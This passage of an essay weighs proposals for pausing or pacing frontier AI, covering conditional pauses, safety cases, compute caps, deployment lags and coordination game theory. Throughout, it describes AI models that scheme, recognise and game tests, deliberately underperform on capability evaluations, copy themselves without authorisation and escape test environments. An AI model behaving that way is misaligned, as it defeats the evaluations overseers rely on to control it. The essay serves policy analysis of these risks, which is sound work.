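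Its rules for ending the halt are also less detailed than its rules for imposing it. The draft specifies the size of a chip cluster and the number of days for declaring it, but leaves the conditions for ending the halt to later negotiation between two rivals. A government that feared its rival would pull ahead after a restart could therefore prolong the halt by refusing to agree, even if every alignment researcher thought the problem was solved. A drafter could fix part of this by setting up a scientific body at the start and giving it a deadline, say five years, to publish the tests that a restart would have to pass. Both governments would then have committed to a standard before either knew which would gain from a restart.

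## The case for continuing only while safety can be shown

Supporters of a conditional pause would let development continue for now but agree in advance on what would stop it. Many of them are as worried as the people who want an immediate halt. They expect a conditional rule to win much wider support, and they want researchers to keep learning from better models until a pause is triggered.

### The 2023 argument

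In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies built very advanced AI soon and on their existing course. If the decision had been his alone, he would have paused AI development immediately. Governments would have stopped work on more capable general models, on the algorithms behind them and on building more of the hardware used to train them. The pause would have ended once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and a new pause would have started before the risk stopped being negligible. Karnofsky thought this cycle could plausibly continue for decades.

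Karnofsky supported conditional pauses anyway because too few people shared his view of the risk. Some thought the dangers far-fetched. Others took them seriously but expected safety research to keep up with the help of better models, and a third group cared more about keeping the United States ahead. People in all three groups could accept that a company should stop under certain conditions. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was getting them to agree that anyone should prepare for a pause, since they could revise the conditions later.

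He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. One reader asked how much this explained his choice of scaling policies over an immediate pause. These interests may have influenced him, but they don't affect whether his argument about coalitions is sound.

Other supporters in the 2023 debate pointed out that a later pause gives alignment researchers more capable models to study. They also expected evidence of danger to build up as models improved. Governments might then be willing to hold a pause for longer, so starting later could leave more total time for research. Companies would also find a conditional rule easier to accept because they would not have to give up anything they were already doing. The drawback is that when the pause comes, a company has to hold back what is probably the most valuable model it has ever made.

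In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger presented scaling policies as an effective way to bring about a pause, and he wanted good ones from governments as well as from all the leading companies. His critics answered that even tests for every known problem cannot rule out unknown ones. Hubinger partly shared this worry, and he hoped that developers would eventually have to prove they understood a model well enough to notice a fault their other tests had missed. He did not predict that anyone would manage this, so the 2023 argument relied on an invention much like the one that cleared Tarn 5.

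Voluntary rules had not become law by February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company had hoped its commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that this "hasn't materialized as of yet". Another reason, according to Karnofsky, was that the old commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments.

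That pressure is a serious problem for any pause that begins at a capability threshold, because the company that would have to stop also takes the measurements. The 2026 proposals try to address this by giving outsiders access to the models and governments the power to stop a developer.

### The letter, the principles and the internal gate

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. The statement followed a breach in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

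The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, with support from a third party. The signatories wanted the government to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, so that none had to slow down alone.

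This is close to the agreement Karnofsky hoped for in 2023. Some of the people who would lose out from a pause had accepted that someone should prepare for one, but they did not specify what would trigger or end it.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining US legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing the frontier itself. Lifland (2026) quotes much of the detail in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations those agencies license, would also test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Under the speed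 limit, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models' capabilities.

The most important provision for a worst-case requirement is a government power to block releases, internal deployment and training that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". A well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Because the power covers training, it would close the gap that let Tarn keep an unlicensed Tarn 5 inside the company and use it to develop Tarn 6.

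It is less clear who would bear the burden of proof. If an agency may block a model only after finding an unacceptable risk, a company could go ahead whenever the evidence was inconclusive. Elsewhere, though, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", which would require the developer to show those improvements. A bill could follow either version, but only the second is close to the "stop unless shown safe" default.

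Amodei does not ask for worst-case assurance, and he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely. He accepts that the risks can never be zero but thinks the right choices can make them very small.

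Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei has to believe that competent operation and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz agrees with him that a federal law should set a minimum for frontier safety while leaving states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Under such a law, a state could impose the stricter burden of proof even if Congress did not.

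Lifland, who works at AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei about how long it would take to make the risk very small. He reads Amodei's essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Lifland thinks it would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. Both would stop if safety looked out of reach, but Lifland thinks it already is on any schedule that one country could keep to alone.

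Hubinger proposed a more specific gate in *evhub's Shortform*, his thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a LessWrong post by Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean (elifland and romeo, 2026), describes Hubinger's November 2026 position. He would slow AI by blocking internal deployment, mostly on the basis of risk assessments, and prefers this to making companies move computing power away from AI research. A developer could then finish training a model but could not use it until the assessment was satisfactory.

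There are good reasons to require companies to show that development is safe before they delegate most of their software research to AI agents. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that competition may push them to delegate this much. People would then oversee less of the work and find it harder to notice accidents or misalignment, and an agent might set up an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company. The resulting damage to later models could be hard to detect and expensive to undo.

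However, a single assessment before deployment may not be enough. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) argues that a model can begin work with largely benign motivations and develop dangerous ones while in use. An approval based on good evidence could therefore be wrong a few weeks later. Assessments would have to continue during deployment, and the reviewer would need the power to withdraw permission. That decision would be much harder than refusing permission at the start, because the company's research would by then depend on the model.

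### Westover's objections

Lifland and Alek Westover both replied to Hubinger in the thread. Westover (2026) set out the objections to safety-case-based pacing at length in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on AI Futures Project's blog on 30 November. In the version he criticises, outside auditors judge the safety case when a company wants to deploy a model.

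Westover's most damaging objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Without settled principles, auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies and others pressed for progress to continue. He expects auditors to approve dangerous models, giving those models an unearned official endorsement.

Hubinger started from much the same premise in 2023 but concluded that developers would have to wait. The two men disagree about what an auditor does when evidence is missing and a lot of money depends on the answer.

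An auditor is more likely to approve an inadequate safety case if the developer can keep resubmitting it. Suppose that an auditor under pressure has a 20% chance of accepting such a case each time, and that the developer may revise and resubmit it every two months. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one acceptance within a year would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The chance would be lower with a stubborn auditor, who is more likely to refuse a case after refusing it once. But the developer still needs only one approval to end the halt. A law could help by allowing developers to reapply only when they have new evidence.

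Karnofsky's remark about understated capabilities indicates that this pressure is real. That example comes from a company assessing itself, though, and an independent agency with secure funding might resist the pressure better. Westover thinks auditors could also favour some companies over others, because it is hard to write an industry standard for an argument nobody knows how to make.

His second objection would apply even if auditors were perfect. He imagines a magic box that always answers correctly whether deploying a model in a particular way would cause direct harm. He argues that relying on the box alone would still be a mistake, like driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may be weaker than expected.

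Suppose that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, and that a company takes three months to stop after an alarm. That length will have grown by a factor of about 1.7 by the time the company stops, so to stop before the dangerous level, the alarm would have to go off at around 60% of it. A rule that forbids training without prior approval reduces this problem, since the next model does not exist while the auditors deliberate, but researchers can still improve algorithms in the meantime. A supporter of conditional pauses could set the threshold lower, but development would then stop sooner, when the danger was harder to demonstrate.

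A third objection is that if a company comes close to building a model too dangerous to deploy, a foreign government could steal the model or the recipe for it and deploy it anyway. Amodei's outline partly addresses this, because his risk assessments cover security as well as alignment. But each assessment covers a particular model, and a thief may be more interested in a training method that researchers developed, with full approval, on smaller models. Westover allows that even with poor security, it might be better to continue until AI systems can help secure the companies, and to pause then.

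Westover also thinks that a promise to stop later makes coordination harder. Rivals have little reason to believe it, whereas a company that makes a real sacrifice today shows that it is serious. If the pause then arrives without warning, governments may have too little time to negotiate. In 2023, supporters of a conditional rule saw it as an advantage that the rule requires no sacrifice at first. This probably does make the rule easier to adopt, but Westover is probably right that it also makes the rule a weaker signal to China or to a competitor.

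Requiring companies to show safety before they continue development could also leave the public with less information about frontier AI than it has now. If a bad test result may stop a company's development, the company has less reason to release models widely or to run tests in which they might misbehave.

One of Westover's lesser worries is that safety-case-based pacing might halt development for too long, delaying benefits or letting an adversary build powerful AI first. This worry is compatible with the fear of easy approvals, because auditors without principles to work from could make both mistakes. For example, a timid auditor might refuse everything after an embarrassing incident, then be replaced a year later by a compliant one who approves everything.

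None of this has led Westover's colleagues to reject the power to block a model. Lifland supports giving the government that power. He expects the judgements to be bitterly contested and sees "many huge problems", but he would still rather have the government make those judgements than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. He disagrees with Amodei and Hubinger mainly about whether this power should be the primary way to slow development.

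### Limits that need no safety case

Westover would start with direct limits under US law as a stopgap, such as a cap on computing power for AI research, a ban on companies using models less than six months old for that research, and a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for it. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and work on alignment.

Larsen and Dean (2026) designed the cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, which model and data it used, and how many hours it ran. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. It would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. Larsen and Dean illustrate how a company might divide its computing before and after a cut.

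| Use of the company's computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer traffic reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company in this example keeps all its chips and more than doubles the share that earns money from customers, so a cap might meet less resistance than a ban on new models. Larsen and Dean suggest a 15% cap, which they estimate would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year.

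They count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The rule has to be strict because a company could otherwise describe its best training experiments as alignment research. The drawback is that some real alignment research would compete for computing power with the work it is supposed to restrain.

A percentage cap also loosens as a company grows. If the company in the table tripled its total computing over the following year, a 20% share would equal 60% of its original total, enough for almost as much capabilities research as before the cut. Westover suggests either allowing no computing for AI research or fixing the limit at 10% of the spending level at the end of 2026. Neither limit would grow with the company.

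Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, accepts that limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree on but thinks they are fairly easy to game. The designers partly agree. In supplements on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say the basic method would not be robust enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. The cap would still have cut its research by more than two-thirds from the level in the table.

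A deployment lag restricts a different input, the models used for AI research. Under a six-month lag, as elifland and romeo define it, a company may use a model for AI research only if the model is at least six months old or is no more capable than those the company had trained six months earlier. Suppose Tarn finishes training Tarn 5 on 1 March. Its researchers can test the model immediately, but until 1 September they have to use Tarn 4 to help design Tarn 6. A freeze is stricter because it bars any model above a set level of capability from being used for AI research, however old the model is.

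The details matter because companies improve a model continuously and save many versions of it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash of each version, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and later as many as 90. The rule would apply once any version in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model already causing damage.

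Training could continue during the wait. annawang argues that if the rule also stopped training, developers would submit fewer versions for testing and build up improved algorithms that they could apply all at once when the wait ended. The proposal is partly a safety measure, since the developer has to spend the time testing, but in this version the model becomes available after a set number of days. If the law instead required the developer to wait until the tests met some condition, the lag would become a safety gate, with all the difficulties Westover describes.

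Lifland told Hubinger in the thread that he and Dean had compared the two kinds of limit and judged a cap about as good as a lag or slightly better, though they might change their minds. A cap slows research immediately because experiments need computing from the start. A lag has more effect in the long run, presumably because it hinders a company little while people still do most of the research and more as AI systems take over. Ignoring politics, they would want both, but if one proved much easier to pass, they would support that one.

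The two sides come closest to agreeing on the waiting period. Amodei's version is a direct limit within a programme that otherwise relies on assessing risks, and Anthropic has agreed to try a waiting period of 14 days. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer period.

An auditor can enforce these rules without deciding whether a model is safe. To enforce the cap, the auditor needs to know how many chip-hours went into capabilities research. A lag based on age requires only a date and a record of which model did the work. A model that behaves perfectly in every test because it recognises tests still has the same waiting period, since no test result can shorten it.

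Some judgement is still needed. A freeze and a lag that depends on a model's capability both require measuring that capability, so a model that deliberately did badly on tests could exceed the limit undetected. Larsen and Dean would also use AI systems, alongside people, to sort a company's jobs into categories, and somebody would have to check that those systems did so honestly. But these questions are narrower than whether a model would ever cause a catastrophe, and people can check samples of the answers by hand.

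Because direct limits are so simple, they can also restrict a safe model and allow a dangerous one. If Tarn 5 is scheming, it will still be scheming on 1 September, when the lag expires and Tarn's researchers may start using it. Larsen and Dean say that the year gained from their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up a more durable regime.

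Westover would seek an international ban lasting until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely. If that were impossible, he would have the United States sabotage China's AI development to gain more time for safety work. His plan only postpones the problem of assurance, because someone would eventually have to decide whether the science was good enough.

Leicht proposes combining limits on inputs, safety gates and limits on speed in sequence. He argues that people who want no new safety requirements could still support slower progress, because it gives legislators and cyberdefenders time to react. A cap or a lag could therefore begin while auditors were still learning to judge safety cases, provided the law specified when safety gates would replace it.

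## The case that the requirement is unworkable

Conditional pauses, caps and waiting periods all assume that a developer can pause or slow down without making matters worse. Many critics doubt this, including some who take the danger seriously. They argue that a halt would reward careless developers, deprive alignment researchers of the models they need to study, and lead developers to work in secret. Some add that no technology could meet a worst-case standard.

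### Stopping alone

Competition creates a collective action problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers stopped, but each has a reason to continue while the others do. If a careful developer stops alone, it hands the lead to a less careful one, and the world may get the same technology slightly later and in a more dangerous form. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted developers to set up a way to pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. The company warned that one developer slowing down could backfire if less cautious ones continued.

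Karnofsky reasoned similarly in February 2026, when he defended Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. Political support for slowing AI as much as safety required was far weaker than he had hoped, and he thought this counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. He wrote that the situation might have been different if governments had been willing to treat AI like nuclear power. He had warned earlier that rules obeyed only by responsible developers could put those developers at a disadvantage in a global race.

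Some of his readers replied that companies help to create the political support they say is missing. If the head of a leading company calls a pause infeasible, legislators have less reason to attempt one. Events later in the year gave this reply some support. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Amodei asked the industry to slow down one Saturday in September, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by that night. The head of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had dissented two days earlier. Agreeing in public takes little effort, and none of these companies stopped. Still, the episode weakens the assumption that nobody would follow a leader.

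Amodei also rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but his promise that Anthropic would stop if safe AI looked impossible complicates the argument. Such a stop would be just as unilateral, and authoritarian states would still be free to continue. Even on Amodei's own view, then, competition justifies continuing only if the careful developer can make its system safer than its rivals would, because a lead does little good if the developer uses it to build something equally dangerous.

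Amodei's promise also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to stop. Anthropic continues by default and would halt only if it became convinced that safe AI is impossible. That is much harder to show than that a particular model is unsafe, because an optimist could still believe in an eleventh alignment technique after ten had failed. Anthropic could therefore keep the promise and never stop, even if nobody ever produced a safety case that would satisfy Tarn's reviewer. Under a worst-case requirement, the lack of such a safety case would be enough for a halt.

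### Against SURA

The blogger Scott Alexander argued against stopping alone in a post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, under which companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who take it seriously must quit even if their employer is better than its competitors, and countries that take it seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries race on. A national worst-case requirement without an escape clause would have the same effect as SURA's rule for countries whenever it caused a halt.

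Alexander supports a negotiated global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it will probably fail, so much of the hope for a good outcome rests on a fallback, Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises Plan C in four steps. First, companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead over the rest. Second, just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. Third, they put all their effort into making one system safe. Fourth, they release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up. A company that stops today would lose the lead that the later steps depend on.

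Decker's *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) gives an economic version of the argument. A company can afford safety measures such as extra monitoring only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

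The argument depends on how likely a rival is to stop if Tarn does. Suppose Tarn has one rival, which is less careful. If both continue, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 70%. If Tarn stops, the chance rises to 95% if the rival also stops, but falls to 60% if the rival carries on and wins the race. Let *q* be the chance that the rival follows Tarn in stopping. Stopping is the better choice if 95*q* + 60(1 − *q*) is greater than 70, so *q* has to be above about 29%. These percentages are invented, but in general, if stopping raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by *G* when the rival follows and lowers it by *L* when the rival does not, stopping is better when *q* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*).

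Alexander thinks that the chance of success is low and the loss from failure is large. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving replied with a plan that would make the loss smaller. A leading company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition for a whole industry, and offer to work with other companies and countries to adapt the definition. Its staff would move to alignment or product work. If the pause did not lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

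| Tarn's choice | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if the rival follows | If the rival carries on | Chance of being followed that makes stopping worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with no end date | 95% | 60% | above 29% |
| Stop, then resume if the rival carries on | 95% | 68% | above 7% |

In the second row, Tarn loses only part of its lead if an attempt fails. Moving staff to other work helps limit that loss. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that employees angry about a pause may break it from inside, or leave and speed up a competitor.

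Irving also disputes Alexander's game theory. By Irving's account, Alexander thinks persuading a company to agree to a conditional pause is always easier than persuading it to stop alone. The obvious reason is that a company willing to stop alone should be even more willing to stop alongside its rivals. Irving answers that a company with a conditional commitment has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies seldom do. A company that stops first only has to decide about its own work.

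Irving is probably right about how a pause would start, but his plan postpones the same difficulty. After a few months, the company would have to decide whether its rivals had followed, and by then it would have strong commercial reasons to conclude that they had not. The company could reduce this problem by announcing in advance which steps by a rival would count as following.

Irving and Alexander disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Irving points out that Alexander admits, deep into his post, that he is arguing against a weak version of unilateral pauses. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's later statement that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. Alexander's second choice is a pause arranged among the companies most concerned about alignment, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange it. Plan C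 therefore includes a pause by some developers while others continue. Much of the remaining disagreement is about when those developers should use their lead.

A developer's lead may be too short for a pause to help much. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month for alignment work when the time comes. A month might be enough to fix a known fault, but if the work takes many years, as Lifland believes, a developer that saves its lead until the last moment will still not have time to produce a convincing safety case.

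Vitalik instead objects that every side can reason the same way. A company that thinks powerful AI is dangerous and believes itself the most responsible developer will conclude that it should hurry. Its competitors can sincerely believe the same about themselves, and if they all act on it, nobody gets the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work. In Tarn's case, the loss from an open-ended stop was ten points because the rival's system was assumed to be ten points more dangerous. If Tarn has overestimated its own carefulness and the true difference is one point, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the rival follows is above 4%.

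Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that the world should prepare in case a global pause fails, and considers this Alexander's best point. But many of the same actions help both plans. Mowshowitz expects reasonable calls to stop would, on balance, improve the odds even under Plan C, though he is unsure and thinks extreme versions could do harm.

Irving's defence does not answer the collective action argument against a strict worst-case requirement, because his pause ends if nobody follows, whether or not anyone has shown that going further is safe. Lifland and his colleagues similarly recommend that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A government could make worst-case assurance the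 condition for resuming if China joined the pause, but if China refused, the government would have to drop the requirement or risk losing the race.

### A race with a winner

If all the competitors agreed to pause, none would have to stop alone. In Alexander's earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead, even though the supporter is proposing that both countries stop training. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* makes a more serious case against mutual pauses, based on a result in game theory called the folk theorem. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can keep cooperating because each expects the others to retaliate if it cheats. This works only if there is a later round in which to retaliate.

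Advanced AI might remove that later round. Suppose the first country to reach a certain level of capability could then improve so fast that the others could not catch up and had to give in. That country would not have to fear retaliation. As that level approached, each country would therefore have a reason to cheat and to expect the others to cheat, especially if nobody could verify compliance.

This argument assumes that a country expects to do better by winning the race than by keeping the pause. Suppose it values a shared pause at 1, sole possession of a safe superintelligence at *W*, and a catastrophe at 0. If cheating would certainly win the race but carries a risk *r* of catastrophe, it is worth (1 − *r*)*W*. The country does better by keeping the pause if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*W*. A risk above 50% is therefore enough to deter cheating if *W* is 2, and a risk above 20% is enough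 if *W* is 1.25. A government that puts the risk at 5% would cheat in both cases.

The prospects for a mutual pause therefore depend partly on what governments believe about the danger. Better evidence that developers cannot control their systems would make cheating less attractive, provided each government knew the other also took the evidence seriously.

Companies could use such evidence in the same way. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers are notified and pause related work. The developers resume only after they have analysed the danger and put precautions in place. A failed test is a much clearer signal than a guess about a rival's intentions, which partly meets Irving's objection to conditional pauses. But the proposal depends on tests that can detect the danger, and a scheming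 model might pass them.

### Learning from more capable models

Nora Belrose argued in her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would hold back alignment research even if every country joined it. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have limited alignment researchers to testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Belrose thought developers could already align those models fairly well, so researchers would have had little more to learn from them.

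To support this, Belrose compared a pause to the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI system to study and relied mostly on theory. Belrose thought this work had achieved very little and had spread several misleading ideas, and expected a pause to bring back the same conditions.

A pause might also make later progress more abrupt. The amount of computing a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. If that continued during a ten-year pause that did not restrict hardware, developers could buy about 16 times as much computing for the same money by the end. If governments then lifted the restrictions all at once, capabilities could jump, and researchers would have less time to notice and correct faults. Belrose thought that nearly all the catastrophic risk from misalignment came from such sudden jumps.

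Some people who replied to the essay said it attacked a straw man. One of them opposed an immediate pause and thought a pause would help only if governments used it to build institutions that would keep reducing risk afterwards. The same discussion included a point in Belrose's favour, that progress may partly catch up after a temporary slowdown, so powerful AI arrives later but the most dangerous period is shorter.

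Developers did not pause at GPT-4, and what researchers have since learned supports part of Belrose's argument. Much of the evidence that models recognise tests comes from later systems, and it was a later system, Mythos 5, that attacked a real software project. Researchers confined to GPT-4 might have missed these problems or treated them as speculation. But Belrose also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, and that optimism has not extended to its successors. Three more years of feedback revealed new faults but did not produce a method that would satisfy a worst-case reviewer.

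Test recognition also weakens feedback, because researchers can correct only the faults they find. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a better model may supply less useful feedback than a worse one. Belrose's answer was that developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, and training adjusts all of it, so a secret plan that did nothing to improve the model's score would probably disappear. But a scheming model might behave well in training because it is scheming. Its score could then match an honest model's, and the score alone would not lead training to favour honesty. Training might still favour the honest model if it is simpler, but nobody has shown that it always is.

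The feedback argument is weaker against an assurance threshold than against the 2023 pause. Development continues up to the threshold, and after a halt researchers can still study every model below it. They could keep learning from those models for some time, particularly if a company moved its capability researchers to alignment, as Irving suggests. They could also train models to hide goals and practise finding those goals.

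Researchers could not study faults that appear only above the threshold. If such faults exist and are the important ones, Belrose is right that the halt would leave researchers without the evidence they need. As in PauseAI's plan, exempting their experiments would help only up to a point, because an experiment near the point of danger needs almost the same assurance as ordinary development.

### Whether any technology could pass

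Nobody has proved that an airliner, a bridge or a vaccine will never cause a disaster. Critics therefore say that requiring proof that AI is safe in the worst case amounts to banning it.

The objection is sound if the rule demands proof, but a worst-case standard can accept a probability instead. An engineer may design a dam for a flood expected once in 10,000 years and then estimate the chance that the dam would fail in that flood. Similarly, a reviewer could assume that Tarn 5 is trying to deceive its developers and ask for evidence that the chance of a catastrophe would still be below one in 1,000.

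Such a standard can be much stricter than an ordinary limit on risk. The risk from scheming is *s* × *c*, where *s* is the chance that a model is scheming and *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it is. Under a limit of one in 1,000, a developer who could show that *s* was at most 1% would need safeguards that keep *c* below 10%. A worst-case reviewer assumes that *s* is 100%, so *c* has to be below 0.1%, which is a hundred times stricter.

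A critic can reasonably call the requirement excessive if scheming is rare, because the developer may have spent years making it rare and would get no credit for that work. But a scheming model would try to build the same clean record as an honest one. One compromise would be to give the developer credit for tests on models with hidden goals but not for good behaviour in ordinary use.

Aircraft manufacturers already work under a limit stated as a probability, so the claim that no technology can meet such a standard is false. Critics have a better objection, which is that aviation reached its present safety after decades of crashes, and the same limit in 1910 would have grounded every aeroplane. This objection assumes that developers can learn from AI's failures as manufacturers learned from crashes, which Scher and colleagues deny for the failures that matter most.

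A standard stated as a probability would still halt development today, because nobody can support a low enough risk estimate for a model that may be deceiving its testers, but it would allow the halt to end. A government could raise the limit, but the permitted risk adds up quickly. AI Futures Project gives an example limit of 1% per company per month. One company operating at that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11%, and three would together run a risk of about 30% if their risks were independent.

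Even if the standard is achievable in principle, a halt might outlast the reasons for it. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a world that stopped AI development is unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, future people are unlikely to forget about it. Bans on human cloning have lasted decades, which is some evidence against her, but far more people would profit from ending a halt on AI than from ending those bans.

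### Secret projects and other countries

A developer that cannot meet the requirement at home may try to continue elsewhere. Belrose predicted that illegal projects in a pausing country would train models remotely on hardware abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs in countries without a pause, in person or remotely, and those countries' governments would encourage investment, hoping to get ahead. Enforcement would become harder every year as chips became cheaper. At the rate Belrose used, a cluster that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in ten years.

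Concealment would be difficult at first, because frontier training needs large data centres and chips from a few suppliers. Governments could also try to control the hardware. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report by the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group concluded that a "hardwired pause" of at least ten years would be feasible if world leaders preferred pausing, provided they could be confident that others were pausing too or that cheating would be detected in reasonable time.

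Under this plan, manufacturers would stop making chips suitable for training advanced models. Over time, governments would replace most or all of the existing ones with chips that run approved models quickly but are of little practical use for training new frontier models, even if stolen. People could keep using AI while the means of building more powerful systems gradually disappeared. This would also reduce the sudden jump that Belrose feared, since developers would have few training chips when the pause ended. But restarting would be slow even after researchers had solved the safety problem, because factories would have to begin making training chips again.

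The plan does not make unwilling leaders cooperate. At most, it shows that a pause could be enforced once the major powers want one. A government that expected to win the race could refuse to give up its chips, and a secret military project could use existing chips before they were all replaced.

Belrose also worried that a global authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which could itself be an existential catastrophe. The risk depends on what the authority has to monitor. Inspecting a handful of chip factories gives it much less power over ordinary people than monitoring researchers and reading their work. But the pressure to monitor research would grow as training methods improved.

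An international worst-case requirement would be harder to enforce than a plain halt. To check a halt, inspectors need to establish that nobody is training large models. A worst-case requirement allows some training, so each country has to trust the other's judgement that a particular model is safe enough. Chinese officials would want to examine the evidence behind Tarn's licence, including the model and perhaps the training methods, which Tarn and the US government would be reluctant to show them. The two countries could agree to stop at a fixed level first and negotiate a shared review process later, but neither could safely accept the other's safety case until that process existed.

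## Whether the assurance can be produced, and how soon

A shared review process would be of little use if no developer could write a safety case worth reviewing. In January 2025, Greenblatt made a detailed estimate of whether a company that built AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work could make a "high-assurance" safety case for it. He defined this as an auditable argument that the total existential risk from the company over its lifetime was below 0.25%. He put the chance of success below 20%.

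Greenblatt's lifetime limit of 0.25% risk is very strict. At the 1% a month that AI Futures Project gives as an example, a company would reach it in about eight days. He chose 0.25% as roughly the risk that would be acceptable, on typical moral views, if no one were under outside pressure to hurry. Delay also does harm, since about 0.7% of the population dies each year, and he had some sympathy for a limit of 1%.

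### From 3% to 0.25%

Greenblatt was pessimistic partly because the company would have to protect its model from theft by the best-resourced hacking operations of the most capable states, which he thought no AI company was likely to manage in four years. But most of his argument would hold even if scheming were the only risk.

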